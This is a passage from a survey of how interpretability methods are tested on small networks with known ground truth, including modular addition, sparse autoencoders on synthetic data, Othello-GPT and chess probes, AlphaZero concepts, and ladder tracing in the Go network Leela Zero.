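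Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in these networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. This is mostly right, but they also found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect agreement. The small gradients may have put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, because both rely on gradients. As with other easy tests, a failure here is stronger evidence than a success, provided that someone has checked that the benchmark did not cause the failure.

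### When researchers know only the rule

Along with his complaint about easy tasks, Casper published two trained networks in February 2023 and challenged readers to recover the hidden rule used to label each network's training data. One was a small image network trained on handwritten digits, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who started on both challenges at a hackathon, found the rule for the image network. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes their solution, which Casper confirmed, and their intervention tests of the explanation. They only partly solved the transformer challenge. Their follow-up, which has the same title, explains how the transformer assigns its labels but does not give the original rule. They argue that finding the rule would be intractable because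 the network never learned it.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepts this as a solution "with some reservations", and *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that he marked it "solved" with an asterisk. These are better tests than most, because the solvers did not choose the task or know the answer. But two skilled people did the work by hand on two very small networks, which provides little evidence about Casper's main worry, how much effort it takes to explain large ones. The transformer also shows why knowing the labelling rule is a poor substitute for knowing the mechanism.

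Modular addition has the same weakness, and researchers have studied it far more. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Many networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Number *a* sits at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is 2π/59 times some whole number.

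The obvious way to add two points on a circle is to add their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the points' coordinates, which a transformer's attention can do. Networks with attention fixed at a constant value instead used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points and checks which slice of the disc it falls in.

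On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from the centre to 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on the clock, lies on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre, towards 9. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. A feed-forward layer can treat the two slices alike by using absolute values, which it can easily compute.

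The two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* a different score:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The clock and pizza formulas both give their highest score to the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle and vanishes when they are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then always the centre. On each of three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's outputs, and the clock formula about 75%. The network compensates for the vanishing factor by using several circles with different spacings, so that inputs opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

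Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, divided by its variation across all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. Strengthening attention moved networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task used circles. All of these networks added correctly, so testing their answers alone would not have distinguished the algorithms.

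*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that the clock and the pizza are really different. It re-examines networks that Zhong and colleagues released and argues that both kinds perform an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. One group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other spacings narrow down the answer until one candidate remains.

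Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped the neurons in the first feed-forward layer by the circle they respond to and examined each group's inputs. In both the clock and pizza networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same filled disc. Adding two points on a circle gives a point in such a disc, and the pizza algorithm begins with this addition. They also prove that the clock's representation cannot arise at this layer if the neurons meet certain symmetry conditions, and report that trained networks nearly always meet them.

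This is strong evidence that the networks start the computation in the same way. But Zhong and colleagues measured mostly at the output, so the two groups may be describing one mechanism at different levels of detail. The task has only 3,481 possible inputs, yet more than two years after the first paper, researchers still disagree about how many algorithms the networks use.

### Many explanations for one network

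This kind of dispute would be easier to settle if the usual tests ruled out all but one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether they do, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

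They first listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to patching exactly as the algorithm's steps would. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

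Across many networks trained on logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search, as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it further. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

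These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, and a network with more neurons than it needs will have many of these. The result for the two XOR algorithms is harder to dismiss, because both scored perfectly on a patching test in the same network.

One response is to accept any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network well enough, even if it is not unique. Méloux and colleagues think this is defensible if researchers state their purpose. Researchers who want the true mechanism need stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

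A network's behaviour can also have more than one valid explanation, so a benchmark can penalise a method for finding a valid explanation that differs from the reference. InterpBench reduces this risk by training its networks with a penalty on any influence from outside the intended circuit, but ordinary networks are not trained this way.

### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data

InterpBench's networks are too small to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because they have too few features to show superposition. Other researchers generate artificial activations without a network. They pick a large set of random directions as the true features, add up a few of them for each sample, and train an SAE on the sums. If the SAE works, its dictionary should contain the original directions.

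*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Three common types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reproduced 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. Reconstruction error is therefore not a reliable sign that an SAE has found the true features, and researchers studying a real language model have no list of true features to check against.

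Recovery seems to depend heavily on how few features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and synthetic data that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless these are extremely sparse, and proposes a reweighted training objective that helps when they are not. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) fits this pattern. Its new training algorithm, GBA, recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions when only three were active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same ratio of 32 features per dimension, but with about 20 active. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, though, since TopK succeeded with 20.

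Independent random features are also unrealistic. In language, some features tend to occur together and some are special cases of others, as "poodle" is of "dog". *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced larger synthetic data with both properties. SAEs trained on this data showed faults already familiar from language models, such as reconstructing well while learning poor features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active features more flexibly, also showed a new fault. They improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions without learning the true features.

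*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this data, with 16,384 known features, to check the scores researchers use to rank SAEs on real language models. A useful score should rise and fall with an SAE's true quality, which the paper measures in two ways. The first is the average cosine similarity between dictionary directions and the true directions paired with them. The second is whether each SAE feature is active on the same samples as its best-matching true feature.

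All of these tests use activations that are sums of a few fixed directions, which is also the assumption behind SAEs. This makes the failures more serious, because the SAEs failed on data that suits them. The successes may not carry over to networks that represent information differently. In modular addition, for example, the numbers lie around a circle in two dimensions, which a dictionary of separate directions describes awkwardly. No network uses the synthetic activations, so even perfect recovery would not show that an SAE finds the features that a real network's computation depends on.

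## Checking representations against the rules of Othello and chess

A game-playing network's activations come from mechanisms it learned in ordinary training, unlike synthetic activations. The rules still determine the board after every move, so a researcher who claims that a feature means "there is a white disc on e6" can test this with a short program that replays thousands of games and counts how often the feature is wrong.

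Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed this kind of check for language models. They trained a transformer on chess games that record each move as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. If a prompt stops after the first square, the model's guesses for the second show whether it has kept track of the piece. The model made legal moves 97.7% of the time, but they judged it only by its outputs. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, later looked inside the same model and sorted many of its 144 attention heads into types such as "checkers" and "window pane", according to which earlier moves they attend to. This classification deliberately leaves out the state of the board, so the rules of chess can't be used to check what these heads do.

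### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore gives the occupied squares directly, but finding the colours requires working through all the captures.

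Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on such lists. It has eight layers with 512 activations per token, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which players can move. The researchers didn't give it the rules or the board, and nothing in its input indicated which squares are neighbours. They trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games and another version on about 140,000 championship games.

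Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%. These figures cover only the top-ranked move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which stays low but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

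Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They compared linear probes with nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
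| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from information about the moves. This is unlikely here, because the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which also passes along some information about the moves. The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was essentially nonlinear.

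They tested whether the network uses this representation by editing it. In each test they chose one square, such as e6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They made the same change in every layer from the fourth onwards, because the later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. If the network relies on the representation, it should then predict the legal moves of the edited board, even though the list of moves in its input has not changed.

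If the edited board had eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight highest-ranked moves and counted every illegal move among them and every legal move missing from them. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after. In a second set of 1,000 tests, the edited boards were positions that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the network cannot have learned the right moves for those positions from its training games.

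### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network, changing only the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. In the best layer, a linear probe with the new labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With the original labels, a linear probe reached 75% and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

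A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Its colour is therefore the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe because a weighted sum with a cut-off cannot compute XOR. The linear probes' poor scores also fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

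The linear probe failed because the researchers chose the wrong concepts, even though they knew the exact contents of every square. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that Othello-GPT does not represent the colours of the discs. The rules of a game determine what is on the board but not how a network represents it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

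The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer, without gradient descent. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Average errors per position | No edit | Gradient descent on nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
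| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A linear representation also makes it easier to trace where information comes from, because a transformer's activations are the sum of its earlier components' outputs. For example, a square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played there, and attention heads in the first layer can copy that information from the earlier moves. Probes could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% after them. Other heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as a network would need to do to represent squares as "mine" and "yours".

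### A collection of local rules

A program that tracks an Othello game would update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT cannot do this one move at a time because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues found a possible substitute when they trained a probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. The probe reached an F1 score of 97% (F1 combines the share of predicted flips that are correct with the share of actual flips that the probe finds). Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs shifted the network's predictions towards those for the board without that flip, cutting the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

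They also found that the network sometimes computes the legal moves before the whole board. They compared the earliest layer in which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer in which the top-ranked moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common towards the end. A shortcut may be enough by then, since the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the network's board representation still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network uses several circuits for the same task.

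*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Jennifer Lin and colleagues found neurons that behave like single if-then rules. One neuron in the second layer activates when a player has just played a4 and there are discs on b4 and c4. It then marks b4, c4 and d4 as the opponent's. Lin and colleagues also found neurons in the middle layers that detect particular patterns making a move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

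Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the contents of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path through a tree has at most four yes-or-no tests, so a path to a high activation gives a short rule, such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine". In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced these well-explained neurons with the outputs of the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but accuracy dropped sharply when they used average values instead.

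They then tested the rules individually. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons matched to the first pattern and ran the network on positions where only the first pattern applied, and on control positions where only the second did. If the rules are right, zeroing those neurons should reduce the square's probability mainly in the first kind of position.

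| Effect on the legal square | Matched pattern, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Matched pattern, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

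Singh and colleagues report that the ablation hurt the matched pattern about 5 to 10 times as much as the control. That figure depends on the measure and on leaving out the 12 squares next to the centre. Over all 60 squares, large drops were three to four times as common for the matched pattern as for the control, and the average drop was less than twice as big. The researchers left out the 12 squares after seeing poor results there, and suggest that neurons serve several patterns at once in that area. Their explanation is plausible, but excluding squares after seeing the results makes the higher ratio less convincing.

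The ablation also rarely removed a move completely. Even for the better 48 squares, the move's probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the same move, and they cite work that found disc-flipping circuits that do not follow local rules. Othello-GPT's board representation is well established, but how the network builds and uses it is only partly understood.

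### Models trained on human games

Nanda and colleagues had little success when they applied their methods to an Othello model trained on human games. This raised the possibility that a network develops a good model of the board only if it is trained on millions of random games, which cover positions that good players avoid.

Later tests of the championship version support this worry. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that the model does not treat two move orders leading to the same board as equivalent. It may predict a move after one order but not after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly, while the model probably relies on memorised statistics.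 The championship version is a weak example of this, because Li and colleagues had found that 5.17% of its top moves were illegal and that the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. Still, comparing two move orders that reach the same position is a good test that neither legal-move accuracy nor probe accuracy includes, and it is easy to run in a game whose rules determine exactly when two positions are identical.

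Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship dataset was too small. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello collections. The models learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine. Memorised games cannot explain this, because in a random sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

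Linear probes classified each square into one of 13 states (empty or one of 12 pieces) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen labeled pieces relative to the player to move, as in the Othello work.

To test whether the model uses this board, he found a piece the model was about to move, such as the pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. The game record in the input still implied that the pawn was there. He then sampled five moves and checked them against a board without the pawn. Without the edit, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on that board, and the illegal ones were usually attempts to move the missing pawn. After the edit, 92.0% were legal.

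Much of this improvement could come from the model no longer moving one piece, which is easier than updating a whole board. But only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited one. These could include moving the queen onto the deleted pawn's square. Karvonen's edit also made the probe's readings for the other pawns less distinct.

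Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as how good the players are. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 on the Elo scale. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. He then computed a direction for skill by subtracting the average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong ones. Adding this direction raised the larger model's win rate against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that a random opening looks like the play of weak players, so the model predicts weak moves unless its activations indicate otherwise.

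### Scoring sparse autoencoders

SAEs learn without labels, but games let researchers check afterwards whether the features match anything on the board. Karvonen and colleagues checked more than 500 SAEs per game, trained on Othello-GPT and on a chess model of the same size, by measuring coverage and board reconstruction.

Coverage measures whether each property on the checklist has a feature of its own. The researchers treat a feature as active when it exceeds a certain fraction of its highest value. For each property, they find the feature that predicts it best and record its F1 score, which is

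2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the feature's activations in which the property is present, and recall is the share of the property's occurrences in which the feature is active. Coverage is the average of the best scores across all properties.

Board reconstruction measures how well the features together reveal the whole position. The researchers use 1,000 games to identify any features that predict a property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they count a property as present whenever any of its reliable features is active. They then compare the predicted pieces with the real ones and average the F1 score over boards.

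An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures differ. Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 200 out of 1,000 positions. One feature is active in 100 of these positions and nowhere else, perhaps because it responds to a knight on f3 next to a castled king. Another is active in 80 of the remaining 100 and nowhere else. The first feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. The second feature's F1 score is 0.57. Coverage uses only the better feature, so it is 0.67 for this property. The reconstruction rule uses both features, so it finds the knight in 180 of the 200 positions and never predicts one that isn't there. If the rule predicts 28 pieces on a board that has 30, and 27 of the predictions are right, the F1 score for that board is 0.93.

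The table shows the best results that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for the positions of the pieces.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

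The SAEs recovered much of the board without labels, and the low scores on untrained networks show that most of this came from what the networks had learned. But a linear probe recovered almost everything from the same activations, so the SAEs missed some of the available information. The gap is especially wide for coverage. High reconstruction with low coverage suggests that the SAEs often split a property such as "knight on f3" between several narrower features, as in the invented example. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the network uses the narrower features, which a checklist of single squares can't show.

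The probes have an advantage in this comparison, since each was trained on the property it has to predict. The result still fits Nanda's later view that simpler methods do better than SAEs when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

Coverage and board reconstruction were useful for comparing SAEs. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 entries did equally well on the usual measures, which are the number of features active at once and the network's performance on the SAE's reconstruction. The larger dictionaries did better on the other two scores. Some features also matched properties that are harder to list, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

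Cao and colleagues ran a different test of label-free methods. They inserted illegal moves into Othello games and tried to detect them from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes trained with labels accurately separated legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn. Their label-free detector measures how far the activations shift from each move to the next and compares the shifts just before a suspect move with those that follow. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying it to SAE features instead of raw activations raised this to about 75% for the best of eight types of SAE. The detector's scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped considerably.

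### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT receives only moves, so it had to learn its board representation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess, Go and shogi, receives the board as input, shown from the perspective of the player to move. Finding a knight on f3 in its activations would not show that it had learned to represent the board, so researchers have to probe for concepts that require further computation.

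In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for a wide range of human chess concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by combining separate scores for things such as king safety, threats and piece mobility. They wrote another 116, including whether a piece is pinned and whether a player has both bishops. Because the functions are programs, the researchers could use them to label positions automatically.

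The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and ran them through saved copies of the network from different stages of its million training steps. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the network's 20 blocks. A block has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that forced the probe to use only a few. For concepts with a range of values, they measured *r*², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. They also ran two controls:

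- A probe on the raw input shows how much of a concept is available before the network has computed anything.
- A probe for random numbers shows whether the method can find a "concept" where there is none.

The results for each concept form a grid of training time against depth in the network. Stockfish's overall evaluation was hardly predictable at first. The *r*² for predicting it started to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 by the tenth block at 64,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts started to improve at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

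Probe accuracy also varied with depth. Probes for checks and for capturing the queen improved over the first several blocks, while the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate kept improving through the whole network. Such a threat depends on a move not yet made, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead, although a probe does not show how a network computes its move. Accuracy for threats in general and for the balance of material peaked in an early block and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts. The network may use them as intermediate results and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

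Some concepts never became predictable, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, which puts a probe limited to a few activations at a disadvantage, so AlphaZero may still take pawn structure into account.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for such captures, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to anticipate the capture. The researchers say this was the first combination of concept, block and training stage they tried, which makes cherry-picking less of a concern.

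"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also tests how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only much later.

### Go terms from players' comments

The source code of some chess engines defines many chess concepts, but much of Go's vocabulary is hard to define in code. "Sente", for instance, refers loosely to having the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used written comments instead. They collected 9,524 full-size Go games with 458,182 comments, which volunteer reviewers had written for weaker players.

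For each position, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment, and trained linear probes to predict this from a network's activations. For comparison, they did the same for 60 ordinary words such as "hope" and "trying". They tested two policy networks, one trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and the other from ELF OpenGo, an open-source system trained by self-play like AlphaGo Zero. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

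| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly more predictable than the ordinary words overall, but some ordinary words also did well. "Opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it often appears alongside certain Go concepts. A probe can therefore score well on a word that is of no use to either network.

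Tomlin and colleagues also wrote programs to detect four patterns on the board, including walls and ladders. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments. Much of the difference comes from noise in the comments. Reviewers often mention things that did not happen in the game, or leave out a threat that both players can see. So a score of 0.63 for "sente" could mean that the network represents the concept poorly, that reviewers use the word inconsistently, or both. A reviewer's choice of words is a much weaker reference answer than a board computed from the rules.

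The probes found the programmed patterns most easily in early layers and the reviewers' terms in later ones. The two networks' scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so learning without human games did not make the self-play network's activations noticeably less compatible with human vocabulary.

### Concepts that a network may not use, and concepts that nobody has named

The AlphaZero and Go studies show at most that a concept is present in the activations, because neither tested whether editing the concept changes play. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their probes might detect something that only correlates with the human concept in the positions they tested.

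Intervening in chess is also harder than changing one disc in Othello. A pinned queen, for example, shields its king from attack. McGrath and colleagues note that a researcher cannot change the position so that the opponent can't capture the queen without also putting the king in check, along with many other changes. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

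There is also philosophical support for requiring an intervention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses accounts on which an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds. By that standard, Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" directions are good candidates for representations, but researchers have not yet tested most of the chess concepts in AlphaZero this way.

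A second limitation affects the Othello studies as much as the others. Every score in them compares a network with a list that people wrote, so a network's score would not drop if it relied on a concept nobody has named. For example, Nanda and colleagues did not expect Othello-GPT to have a separate "flipped" direction representing flipped discs, and a checklist of the contents of the 64 squares would not have included it.

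McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to get around this by breaking AlphaZero's activations into a small number of recurring patterns without using labels. Some patterns related to the choice of move, but the researchers call the findings preliminary, and a person still had to decide what each pattern meant. Other researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not seem to have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

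## Tracing how Go and chess networks choose a move

Probing AlphaZero showed which human concepts its activations contain, but not how the network chooses a move. In 2023 Haoxing Du and colleagues tried to trace part of that process in the Go network Leela Zero. They borrowed their methods from research on language models, particularly the patching experiments used to find the indirect-object circuit.

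Du chose Go partly because researchers knew little about how Leela Zero's policy network predicts the result of a search, or whether it has to search internally. Go also seemed more likely than chess to require general algorithms. In chess, simple tables that score each piece by the square it stands on work reasonably well, so a network might get far by memorising. Go has only one type of piece and a larger board. The opponent captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties (the empty points next to it), so a Go network has to recognise how many liberties a group has, whatever its shape and position.

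Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo, which was probably the stronger program, because KataGo's inputs include hand-written features, such as whether a move catches stones in a ladder. If a network is given the answer, there is no ladder-reading to explain. Leela Zero's inputs are only the stones and whose turn it is.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

In Go, each of the attacker's moves in a ladder leaves the defender's stones with one liberty, and extending gives them only one more, so the ladder zigzags across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses them all. A ladder breaker is a defending stone already on the ladder's path. When the ladder reaches it, the defender effectively gains an extra turn and escapes. The attacker should therefore continue a ladder only if there is no breaker.

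Du and colleagues generated 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. They averaged the log probability that the policy network gave to the move continuing the ladder. The average was −0.925 (a probability of 39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one.

They then ran the network on the positions without a breaker and patched in activations from the matching positions with one. They scored each patch by how much of the gap it closed:

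effect = (log *p* after patching − log *p* without breaker) ÷ (log *p* with breaker − log *p* without breaker)

A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and a patch that makes the network respond as if the breaker were there scores 100%.

Leela Zero has 40 layers of 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid with one activation per board point. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. By the formula, this lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although the patch changes only 1,805 of the network's roughly 3.7 million activations. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the probability to about 27%.

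The information also appears about as early as it can. Each layer can move information by at most two points in any direction, so in one of the example positions the breaker cannot affect the ladder move before layer 4. By that layer, the activations in channel 118 differ sharply between the two boards.

Channel 118 does not detect ladders, however. Moving one black stone to remove the ladder completely changed the network's move probabilities but barely changed the activations in channel 118, so some other part of the network must recognise the ladder. The result covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, though preliminary work found a similar early feature for each of the others. The network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately, perhaps because strong players rarely play ladders out, so Du and colleagues used only two starting lengths.

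### Where the tracing stopped

Du and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, to test whether a list of components explains a behaviour. The researcher first states which parts of the network matter. Those parts then run on the input of interest, and everything else runs on a different input. If the list is right, the behaviour should persist, because the other parts are irrelevant to it. Using a different input also avoids the abnormal states that setting parts to zero can cause. The percentage in the ladder experiments is a special case, in which the patched parts run on the board with a breaker and all the others run on the board without one.

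A full circuit for ladders would have been much larger than any circuit researchers had mapped. Leela Zero has 10,240 candidate components if each channel in each layer counts separately. The indirect-object study had only 156 because it treated each attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small as one component. About 100 of the 256 channels had an effect of less than 1% when patched, but excluding them still left too many. Du judged a search for the whole circuit computationally intractable and doubted that a person could make much sense of a huge list of channels.

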